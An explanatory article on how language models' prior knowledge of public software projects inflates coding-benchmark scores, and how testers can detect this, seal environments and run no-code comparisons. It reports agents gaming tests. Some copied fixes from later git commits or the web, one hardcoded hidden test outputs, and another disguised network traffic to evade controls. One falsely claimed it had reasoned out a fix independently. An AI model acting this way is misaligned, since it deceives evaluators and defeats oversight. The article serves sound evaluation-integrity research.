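# Prior knowledge in tests of language models on well-known open-source projects: detecting and controlling it

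## What a model may already know about a public project

Researchers often test language models on real software, mostly open-source projects, whose code is public. Models train on the same projects, so a model can have prior knowledge of a project before a test begins, meaning whatever it learned about the project in training. This matters most for questions about project internals (file layout, function names, algorithms, default values and the reasons behind the design), which a person new to the project would have to look up.

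Django, a framework for building websites in Python, checks usernames against a pattern stored in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The pattern accepts letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, and an earlier version also accepted a stray line break at the end of the name. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the path, the faulty pattern and the corrected one without being shown any code. The prompt contained little more than an identifier for the bug fix and a request to reproduce it word for word.

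Suppose another model gives the same answer while it can search Django's repository (the project's files and their history). It may have searched for "username", opened the file and copied the line. It may instead have remembered the line from training and would have given it without the repository. It could also have guessed the path, since `validators.py` is an obvious name for such a file. A grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these happened. A log of the files the model opened is of limited help, because a model that remembers the path will also open the right file, only sooner. Testers therefore distinguish a no-code condition, in which they ask the question without giving access to the project's code, from a with-code condition, in which the code is in the prompt or open to search.

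### How a project gets into training data

A well-known project appears many times in a model's training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed inventory of one training collection. The collection includes the latest version of public repositories on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, along with issues (bug reports and feature requests, and the discussion of them) and pull requests (proposed code changes, with reviewers' comments). It also includes the documentation of popular packages, programming blogs and tutorials, 3,541 free textbooks, and about 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers. The same Django function can appear in nearly all of these sources.

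A project's code can also turn up in forks, the copies of a repository that other people make and modify. Lozhkov and colleagues removed near-duplicate files using Jaccard similarity, which here is the number of five-token runs two files share divided by the number that occur in either. They treated files scoring above roughly 0.7 as duplicates and kept one, preferably from the repository with the most stars and forks. For a famous project, this tends to discard the copies and keep the original. Forked files that differ enough from the original also remain, as does code quoted on Stack Overflow, which the team did not deduplicate.

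The collection is two years old but still in use. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls it the current industry standard, and *OctoLong* (2026) lists it as a training source, along with GitHub issue and pull-request discussions. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) uses the text around code, starting from 590.7 million GitHub issues and pull requests and 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site. Training data can also include the reasons for design decisions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes most of the Python Enhancement Proposals, in which Python's developers argue for changes to the language.

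Newer training recipes go further and teach models how a project's files and changes are connected. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. The same project can appear in the training data as a whole repository with related files side by side, as a series of merged pull requests with their issues and reviews, and as a commit history that runs from a file's first state to its last. The data includes 12.1 million pull requests. Each example shows the model a date, a file tree and some code, and trains it to reconstruct the developers' change, which is very nearly the task in bug-fixing benchmarks.

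Developers know this and filter their training data. Singhal and colleagues remove the repositories used in SWE-bench, the best-known of those benchmarks, along with their forks. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a similar recipe, drops every pull request from the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a curated part of SWE-bench, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions a filter for "benchmark-contaminated" repositories. These filters protect less than they seem to. *daVinci-Dev* started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had already been pretrained, so its filter could not remove anything from that earlier training. The filters also cover only the projects in particular benchmarks, so they don't help someone who writes new questions about another famous project. Prior knowledge may even be more likely for such a project than for an average one, because part of the *daVinci-Dev* data comes from the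 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub.

One limit on what a model can have seen is its training cutoff, the date after which, by the developer's account, material is absent from the training data. Testers can easily confuse it with the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's model specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* describes as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. A tester who used the first date would treat a bug fix from April 2025 as unseen when the model may have trained on it. Current models leave only a short period of unseen material to test on, since Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet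 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

### What a model may retain

A model's memory of a project can be more or less specific. The least specific level is general architecture, for instance that Django lets a site plug in different back ends for logging users in. Next come the names of files and symbols (functions, classes, variables), such as `ModelBackend.authenticate`, and then the logic of a fix, meaning what had to change and why. The most specific level is verbatim recall, where the model reproduces stretches of code or prose word for word.

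*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) graded models' recall of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on almost this scale. Human experts gave a model the task's identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue each round and checked the model's answers for task-specific content that was not yet in the prompt. The model had no access to the code, fix or tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it reached the top grade by producing concrete patch content or details of the tests. I would put more weight on the second figure, since a model can guess a file name correctly without remembering it.

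Different degrees of recall are easy to confuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 printed the exact fix for a bug in Django's `authenticate` when given an identifier and half a sentence of the issue. The model correctly made the function stop at once if the username or password is missing. But it put that check before the lines that look for the username under a site's own field name, and Django's developers put it after them. On a site that identifies people by email address, the model's version could reject valid logins. GPT-5.2 reproduced the logic of the fix and most of its wording. This is strong evidence that it remembered the fix, but it did not recall the whole change verbatim.

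Memory of a project can also be divided into item recall and project familiarity. Item recall is memory of one particular test question or its solution, such as producing the username fix from its identifier. Project familiarity is general knowledge that helps with any question about the project, such as knowing that Django's database fields are defined under `django/db/models/fields/`. Using newly written questions prevents item recall but doesn't reduce the effect of familiarity.

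In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried to separate recall of specific benchmark tasks from familiarity with the projects. They gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, without any code, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file in 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Scores were lower on newer issues from the same projects, which they interpret as a sign that the models recalled the benchmark tasks. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, the best scores were only a little over half, which they attribute to familiarity with the benchmark's own projects. Both interpretations are uncertain, because most of the newer issues postdate the benchmark but not necessarily the models' training, and the seven other projects include NumPy and pandas, which models also already know. The gap between the two sets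 of projects therefore can't show the full effect of familiarity.

A model can be trained on test questions, answers or their sources, which is called contamination, without memorizing them. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines just before each piece of code that a fix had changed and had them continue. The models reproduced at least one changed piece exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. All the projects had been public for years, so the models had probably trained on most of this code, yet in most tasks they did not reproduce any changed piece exactly. They may still have retained the fix's location or logic. Some of the exact matches may also be luck, since a changed piece can be a single short line.

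### The usual tests

To build one such test, *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing or the software failed to install or run. That left 2,294 tasks.

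In each task, the model receives the text of an issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the issue. The issue text averages 195 words, and the codebase averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The evaluators apply the change and run tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed until the real fix, while others already passed and should still pass. The developers' own change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution, though a model may solve the problem in another way. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which every test passes.

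Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required details it didn't mention. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3%, and chose 500 from the rest. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, long before the training cutoff of any current model.

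Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, considered whether memory affected the results by comparing tasks from before and after 2023. They found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when it received the files that needed editing. They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a later version of the code. With scores that low, though, any effect of memory would have been hard to detect. By August 2024 OpenAI had warned that large models were likely to be contaminated on these tasks, and in February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

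Prior knowledge of a project helps a model most when the tests require details that the issue doesn't give. One Django task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. A model that had only read the code and the issue would have had little reason to choose that name.

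Later benchmarks extend the same format. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, issues that contain images, and new features instead of bug fixes. Other tests, such as SWE-QA, score a model's answers to questions about a whole codebase.

### Which claims prior knowledge undermines

Whether prior knowledge distorts a test result depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model helps Django developers, the test has no reason to exclude the model's general knowledge of Django, which is part of what makes it useful to them. Recall of specific test items is still a problem, because a developer with a new bug needs a fix that nobody has written yet. A score that relies on remembered fixes to old bugs will overstate how much the model helps.

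Prior knowledge does much more to undermine the claim that a model can understand a codebase it has never seen. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on private code, and suspect that the benchmark is easier than unfamiliar private projects of similar complexity. Training data gives some support for this, since the existing code datasets that *CIDR* (2026) reviews draw exclusively on public repositories. For this claim, familiarity with the project is as misleading as recall of specific test items, and writing new questions about Django removes only the recall.

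Prior knowledge also distorts claims about tools, though less obviously. Suppose a documentation or search tool supplies the answers to 80 of 100 questions, regardless of what the model already knows. On a project the model has never seen, the model scores 0 without the tool and 80 with it. On a famous project, it might already know 70 of the answers. If the tool does equally well on the questions the model knows and those it doesn't, it adds 24 of the missing 30, raising the score from 70 to 94. The tool's measured benefit is then 24 points instead of 80. A tester who ran only the test on the famous project, and only with the tool on, would instead overstate the benefit by crediting the tool with all 94 points.

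Rankings of models have a similar weakness. A model that scores higher than another on a public project may reason better about code, or it may have trained on more of that project's history. The cause hardly matters when choosing an assistant for that project, as long as the questions are new. It matters more when predicting which model will do better on a company's private code, because the ranking may be reversed there.

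## Ruling out answers that come from the prompt, the files or the web

A model may give a suspiciously good answer because it found the answer during the test, in the question itself, in the files or on the web, rather than remembering it. Testers should check for this first, because it is easier to establish than memory and needs a different remedy. The same questions may still work once testers remove the answer or block access to it, whereas a remembered answer calls for new questions or another project. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that run commands and edit files on their own over many steps.

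### The question gives the answer away

Bug reports often contain the fix. One Django issue about password-reset links that stay valid too long also gives the fix, which is to add the user's email address to `_make_hash_value()`. A model that receives the whole text has little left to work out.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025), a thesis revising a study first published with colleagues in 2024, measured how often this happens. It covered 251 SWE-bench tasks that GPT-4 had passed using SWE-Agent, then the best open-source system on the leaderboard. Three developers read each issue and compared the model's patch with the gold patch. In 57 tasks (22.7%), the issue or its comments stated the solution outright, and in 27 more (10.8%) they gave a strong hint. Another 62 patches (24.7%) were wrong, incomplete or in unrelated files, and passed only because the tests were weak. SWE-bench Verified also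 had leaks, in 43 of the 112 tasks passed.

Without all these cases, the resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 4.58%. That is too low, because the calculation counts every leaky task as a failure, even if the model could have solved it without the leak. Aleithan also deleted the leaked text from 64 issues that a different system had solved, and that system still solved 39. Some of the 25 losses may be ordinary variation between runs. But the deletions weren't thorough. One edited Django issue still names the faulty function and quotes the faulty line.

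The percentages are rough. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, *Some critical issues with the SWE-bench dataset*, pointed out that the leaderboard's rules forbid using the issue comments, so a solution that appears only there should not count as a leak. They also found that one of the "incorrect" patches was correct. It calls `reversed(self.dict.keys())`, which gives the same result as the gold patch's `reversed(self.dict)`.

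Leaks are rarer when people write the task descriptions for the test, as they did for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had engineers review those tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Many had flawed tests, but the paper lists leakage as the main defect in only 22. One description specified a change to the error handling around a particular decryption call. The repaired version specifies only which error the application must report.

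To find such leaks, a tester can search each question for file names, function names and distinctive strings from the reference answer, then read the question and answer side by side. Liang and colleagues exclude issues whose text contains a file path. A leaking question can be rewritten to describe the desired behaviour without saying how to achieve it. Cutting too much can make a task unsolvable, so Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original description nor the solution, solve each rewritten task from its text.

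### Later versions in the project's history

To recreate a bug, testers set the code back to the commit (saved version) just before the fix. Git, which stores the project's history, keeps the later commits in a hidden `.git` folder unless someone removes them. An agent can list them with `git log --all` and read the fix.

A 2025 report on SWE-bench's GitHub page, "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation", showed that agents were finding the fix in later commits. The maintainers' code for hiding those commits had not fully worked. They corrected it and said that the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs, though they had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check old runs. Similar reports followed about SWE-bench Pro. Disconnecting the network doesn't prevent this, because the later commits are on the agent's own disk. In the environments that *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes,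 the main branch is typically thousands of commits ahead of the version the agent is asked to repair.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the later commits lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro from 57.45% to 50.58%, Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32. Opus 4.6 opened the fixing commit with `git show` in only 4.67% of tasks, so part of its loss must come from other commands or from chance. The prompt also matters, since access to later commits raised two Qwen models' scores by 17 and 21 points when the instructions told them to inspect the history.

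A partial clean-up can also go unnoticed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the setup code for SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with other programming languages, removed later commits from Python projects but not from the rest. Agents could use pull request numbers in the task descriptions to find the fixes. After a proper clean-up, none of eight models scored higher, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

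One can check the Git history by running `git log --all` in the finished environment and looking for commits newer than the starting version, which could reveal the answer. *Arctic-SWE* gets rid of these commits by deleting every branch and tag, removing links to remote copies, and then having Git erase the commits that nothing points to any more. It is simpler to delete the history and start a new one with a single commit.

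The simpler remedy also covers bugs that developers have fixed before. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that an old bug had returned. The agent searched the history for the issue number, found a commit with the exact change it needed and followed it almost line for line. It mentioned "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that the commit was older than the bug. If so, deleting only later commits would have left the answer in place. But real developers consult old commits too, so a test of that skill has to keep them.

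### An installed copy of the package

The test environment may contain a second copy of the project, installed as a package and newer than the code under test. The security company Endor Labs describes an agent that found one in `.tox`, the folder where a Python testing tool keeps its installations. After reading it, the agent wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", although the log showed no such reasoning before that point. The agent then copied the fix character for character, including a comment with an issue number.

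Even without readable source code, a copy of the project can reveal that a bug has been fixed. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data, the environment contained a version of jq built after the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

A tester can find other copies of the project by searching the whole disk for the package's name and a distinctive line from the fix. The tester can then install the project from the code under test and delete the other copies, including caches and build folders. Packages that bundle the project's code need the same search.

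### A web search finds the fix

Fixes to public projects are also on the web. The coding-tool company Cursor studied how often agents fetch them, as Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026). An AI auditor read the logs of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. The auditor saw each task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed.

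According to the auditor, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench fixed the version history problem. One agent found a web page that showed the hidden tests and the gold patch.

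Jain then replaced the whole version history with a single commit, blocked the web except for package registries (where developers download packages), and reran the tests. The table shows some of the results alongside the history-only comparison for Opus 4.6.

| Source | Test | Model | Route closed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | 87.1% | 73.0% |
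| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | history and web | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | history and web | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | history and web | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | history and web | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | history only | 57.5% | 50.6% |

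The 63% overstates how much of Opus 4.8's score depended on finding the known fix. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks without it, closing the routes would have lowered its score by about 55 points (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by 14. Dan and colleagues saw the same pattern on 351 tasks that a model solved while copying solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So models often look up fixes that they could have produced anyway, but neither comparison shows whether they would have done so by reasoning or from memory.

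The size of the effect also varies between setups, so a tester can't use a figure from another study to correct their own scores. Removing later commits alone lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost 7 points, yet in Jain's runs on the same test, closing both routes lowered it by less than 1 point. Jain notes that the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

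Web retrieval usually appears in the log as a download command or a request to a code-hosting site. Blocking particular sites is a weak remedy. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, blocks five GitHub addresses but warns that its fixes may be incomplete. Jain's exception for package registries also leaves a gap, because a registry may offer a later release of the project under test. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the model's address. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a Go package server as traffic to that address, and the network controls blocked it.

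### Comments and tests give the answer away

A model can sometimes find the answer in a project's current files more directly than the tester intended. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked a model to run three scripts and report the labels on the final graph. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting script without running any of the scripts. Similarly, a question about why a function retries three times tests little reasoning if a comment above the function gives the reason.

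A code comment that states the answer is a problem if the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out what code does. The tester should then remove the comment or choose another question. In a test of how well a model finds information in a codebase, reading the comment is a good way to answer. Searching the project for the key words of each reference answer will find most such comments.

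Tests cause more trouble, because they can contain the exact result that the grader checks for. Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the expected error message. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of this, such as code that special-cases a test's sample inputs or file names. The remedy is to keep the grading tests out of the environment until the agent has finished.

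### Telling lookup from memory in a run's log

The most useful way to read a log is to find where each specific detail in the answer, such as a path, a function name or a constant, first appears. If it first appears in the question or in a command's output, the model had a source for it during the test. Otherwise, the model recalled or guessed it.

An agent that opens the right file at once, without listing folders or searching, may have remembered the path, especially if the path is hard to guess and the issue does not mention it. If the agent instead opens a later commit and copies the change, it has looked the answer up. It may also remember the fix, but the run is not evidence of that.

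Mohl and colleagues report a clear case of apparent memory. In a test of attacks on known security flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the secret key built into a program called D-Tale "is known to be 'Dtale'", although neither the prompt nor any command output had contained the key. It then used the key to forge a login cookie and passed the task. The model could easily have guessed the key from the program's name, but "is known to be" sounds more like recall. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence than the order of events, as the `.tox` case shows.

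Large tests produce too many logs to read by hand, so Mohl and colleagues tried using models to flag runs with access to the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that human graders had identified and cleared 84% of the rest. Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and cleared 95%. If 100 of 1,000 runs had access to the answer, GPT-5.4 would flag 70 of them at these rates, along with 144 runs that had no access, so a person still has to check the flags. These error rates are also a reason to treat the Cursor auditor's percentages as estimates. For a spot check, Mohl and colleagues calculate that reading about 75 logs and finding no violations would rule out a rate above 5%, assuming the readers would notice 80% of violations.

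An easier check, which needs no logs, is to count how many submitted patches contain the gold patch exactly, ignoring comments. SWE-bench (2025) published a script that does this. The average on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7% and the highest normal value was 13%, so the maintainers now query any submission above 20%. One submission reached 78.7%, apparently because its makers had uploaded the wrong file. A high rate can result from either memory or lookup, and a model that changes a few words as it copies can still have a low rate.

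### A checklist for sealing the test environment

1. Compare every question with its reference answer, remove whatever gives the solution away, and have someone solve the edited version from its text alone.
2. Replace the version history with a single commit. If grading needs the original history, store it outside the agent's environment. CAIS moves it to a hidden folder on the same disk, where a determined agent could find it.
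3. Search the whole disk for other copies of the project and for distinctive lines from the fixes.
4. Install everything the agent will need in advance, then block all network access except to the model. Also switch off web tools that run outside the environment, since a block inside it will not stop them.
5. Keep reference answers and grading tests elsewhere until the agent has finished, then grade its changes in a fresh copy of the environment. Dan and colleagues caught agents forging packages they could not download, and these forgeries passed when graded in the agent's own environment.
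6. Try to break the seal by telling an agent to find the existing fix by any means, and read what it does.
7. Keep complete logs, check a random sample and publish the network and history settings with the score.

Some testers restrict commands instead. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) disables web fetching, forbids `git log` and `git show`, and fails any otherwise successful run that used either command. This is easy to add to an existing test, but an agent can read the same commits in other ways. Composer 2.5, for example, applied a fix with `git cherry-pick`. The rule also fails agents that looked only at old commits. Any ban on web access also prevents agents from seeing the screenshots or discussions that some issues link to.

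Sealing the environment does not affect what a model learned in training. After Dan and colleagues sealed their environment and repaired or removed the faulty tasks, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. The fixes for these tasks were all public before the model's release, so the model may still have solved some of them from memory.

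## Asking the questions without the code

After sealing the test environment, a tester can find out how much a model already knows by asking it the same questions without access to the project. Correct answers must then come from training, clues in the question or guessing. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects, including Django. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models averaged 0.50 without the code and 0.86 when they could read it.

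Some of the 0.50 comes from the scoring method, and some from answers that a good programmer could have guessed, so it doesn't mean the models remembered half of the answers.

### Running the no-code condition

The no-code and with-code conditions should differ only in access to the project. The tester keeps the questions, model settings, answer format and scoring the same, and switches off every tool, including web search. The grader should not be told which condition an answer came from. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the grading model received only the question, the reference answer, a list of key points and the answer to grade.

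Each question needs a new conversation, because one question can contain the answer to another. Zhang and colleagues ask where `ipartfrac`, a function in the mathematics package SymPy, is called and how its data flows through `migcdex`, `igcdex` and `gcdext`. A later question might ask for one of these four function names, which would already be in the conversation.

A single run per question isn't enough, since a model may answer differently the next time. With five runs, a tester can tell a question the model always gets right from one it got right once by luck. Grading the same answer several times also helps, but it only evens out the grader's variation.

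The prompt should allow "I don't know" as an answer and explain how that answer is scored. If it scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can't lower the model's score. A cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered, so it helps to repeat the test with an answer required. The tester should report the two results separately.

Before these coding tests, *LongBench* (2023), a test of how well models use long documents, asked its questions without the documents and proposed the difference between the scores with and without them as a measure of understanding. That difference is harder to interpret for a famous software project. A model that can't answer from memory alone may still remember enough to open the right file, so some of the improvement with the code may depend on prior knowledge. The difference can also understate the model's understanding, because the model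 might have worked out some of the remembered answers by reading the code.

Comparing the two conditions question by question is more informative. If the model answers a question correctly only when it has the code, access to the code probably mattered. If it answers correctly both times, the test can't show whether it used the code.

### Correcting for guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its observed score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives:

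*k* = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so a score of 46% becomes (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 28%.

If a tester counts "I don't know" as wrong and then applies the correction for guessing, a model that gives that answer when it is unsure scores lower than one that guesses. The simplest fix is to credit each "I don't know" at the chance rate. A model that gets 36 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 40 then receives 36 + 10 = 46 points, which the correction again converts to 28%.

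*LongBench v2* (2024), a later test with four options per question, has 50 questions about code repositories. Five models scored between 22% and 38% on them without the code, and between 28% and 56% with it. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scored 12% without the code and 41% with it. GLM-4-Plus, which had the best score without the code, went from 17% to 28%. The smaller GLM-4-9B had a higher uncorrected score without the code (34%) than with it (28%), but the difference is only three questions.

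*LongBench v2* suggests that models may have seen some of these repositories in training, but the evidence is weak. A model that guesses at random would score at least 38% on 50 questions about 3% of the time, and with five models tested, one could have reached that score by chance. Together the five got 81 of 250 answers right. Guessing alone would rarely produce that many, but clues in the wording of the options could have helped all five.

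Refusals may also have lowered some no-code scores. On the questions about structured data, GLM-4-Plus scored 6% without the material, far below chance, presumably because it often declined to choose. *LongBench v2* separately reports scores that give 25% credit for answers without a valid choice, but its comparison with and without the material appears to use scores without this credit.

The correction also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model with some general programming knowledge might rule out two of the four options every time. It would then score 50%, or 33% after correction, without knowing any of the answers.

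### Scoring written answers

Lucky guesses are less likely with written answers, but graders may reward qualities that have little to do with knowing the project. In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Without the code, the models scored between 50.80 and 61.41 out of 100. The best of them, GPT-5.1, reached only 70.79 as an agent with access to the repository, which makes the code look almost unnecessary.

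The grader gave up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, so a wrong answer could still earn points for being relevant and clear. Without the code, GPT-5.1 scored 61 points, of which 33 were for relevance and clarity and only 9.62 were for correctness. On correctness, completeness and reasoning alone, its score rises from 47% without the code to 64% with it, which is almost twice the gain in its total score.

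*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even greater contrast on less famous projects. Without the code, most models scored 8 or 9 out of 10 for relevance and clarity, but the off-the-shelf models scored between 2.3 and 3.4 for correctness. Their total scores were still around half of the maximum.

One of Zhang and colleagues' three scoring criteria, specificity, has a similar problem. Answers score higher for naming particular files and functions, so an invented file name can raise the specificity score even though it lowers the accuracy score. On a separate set of 100 questions based on the projects' documentation, models without the code scored between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for specificity, but only 2.4 to 3.3 for accuracy.

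The headline figure for the benefit of code access, 0.23, also comes from these 100 questions. On the 528 main questions, whose answers a model can find in the code itself, the benefit was 0.36. The documentation questions were easier to answer without the code, with an average score of 0.63 against 0.50 for the main questions. Models may remember a project's documentation better than its implementation, but documentation also covers more general matters that are easier to guess.

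A tester should therefore compare the conditions on correctness alone, or at least report it separately. Who wrote the reference answers also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them for Zhang and colleagues and then had the highest no-code score, 0.56. It may have memorized more than the other models, or its answers may have included the same facts it had put in the references.

### Naming the file that needs fixing

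A file path is much easier to grade than an explanation. Liang and colleagues asked ten models which file to change, without showing them the code, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched any file in the gold patch. The table gives the models' range and average accuracy, first for all issues and then for those that contain neither a file path nor an import statement.

| Task set | Tasks | All issues: range | Average | No path or import: range | Average |
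|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67% | 50–70% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 64% | 50–65% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 50% | 31–50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 46–56% | 50% | 31–47% | 37% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 17–51% | 34% | 15–50% | 33% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 20–36% | 25% | 6–25% | 12% |

The last two sets are of little use for measuring memory, because RefactorBench gives very short instructions for reorganizing code and the C# tasks use another programming language. The other four are more comparable.

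These numbers come from the paper's charts, which don't match its text. Liang and colleagues write that the models scored 50–68% on newer issues from the same projects and below 53% on the other popular projects, but the charts show 43–59% and 46–56%. The text makes the newer issues look clearly easier for the models, but the two averages in the charts are almost identical.

One of Liang and colleagues' main conclusions is that the models are biased towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench. If so, the models should also do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, but only four models did. Four others did better on the other projects, and two scored the same on both. The models' advantage of about 17 points is limited to the older issues that are in the benchmark, which is better evidence for item recall than for a bias towards the projects.

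This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the newer issues may be harder to locate for other reasons, such as changes to the projects' files since the models were trained. The result also doesn't rule out project familiarity, since the models have prior knowledge of the other projects too.

Liang and colleagues also take the slightly lower scores on other SWE-bench tasks as a sign that models have had extra exposure to SWE-bench Verified. The gap of three or four points is too small to support that conclusion with a sample of 200 tasks. Human reviewers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could also explain the gap.

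Removing the issues that contain a path or an import, which make up 27% of SWE-bench Verified, lowers the models' average accuracy from 67% to 59%. This implies that the models got about 90% of the removed issues right. The remaining issues can still contain strong clues. An issue about scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV`, for instance, suggests a file with "ridge" in its name.

Masking file paths in the issue does not control for memory. *SHERLOC* (2026), a system that searches a repository for the faulty file, scored 81.27% on SWE-bench Verified with the original issues and 79.96% with the paths masked. *SHERLOC* presents this as evidence that the result depends on exploring the code and not on familiarity with the projects, but the model can still remember a path that has been removed from the prompt.

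### The same test on other benchmarks

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects. They drew these issues from Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain, and replaced any that were too vague. They also used 159 issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated set of tasks in the style of SWE-bench. One version of the test gave the models only the issue, and another added a list of the project's files, without their contents.

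The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much depends on the definition of success:

| Task set | At least one correct file: issue only | With file list | Every correct file: issue only | With file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% |

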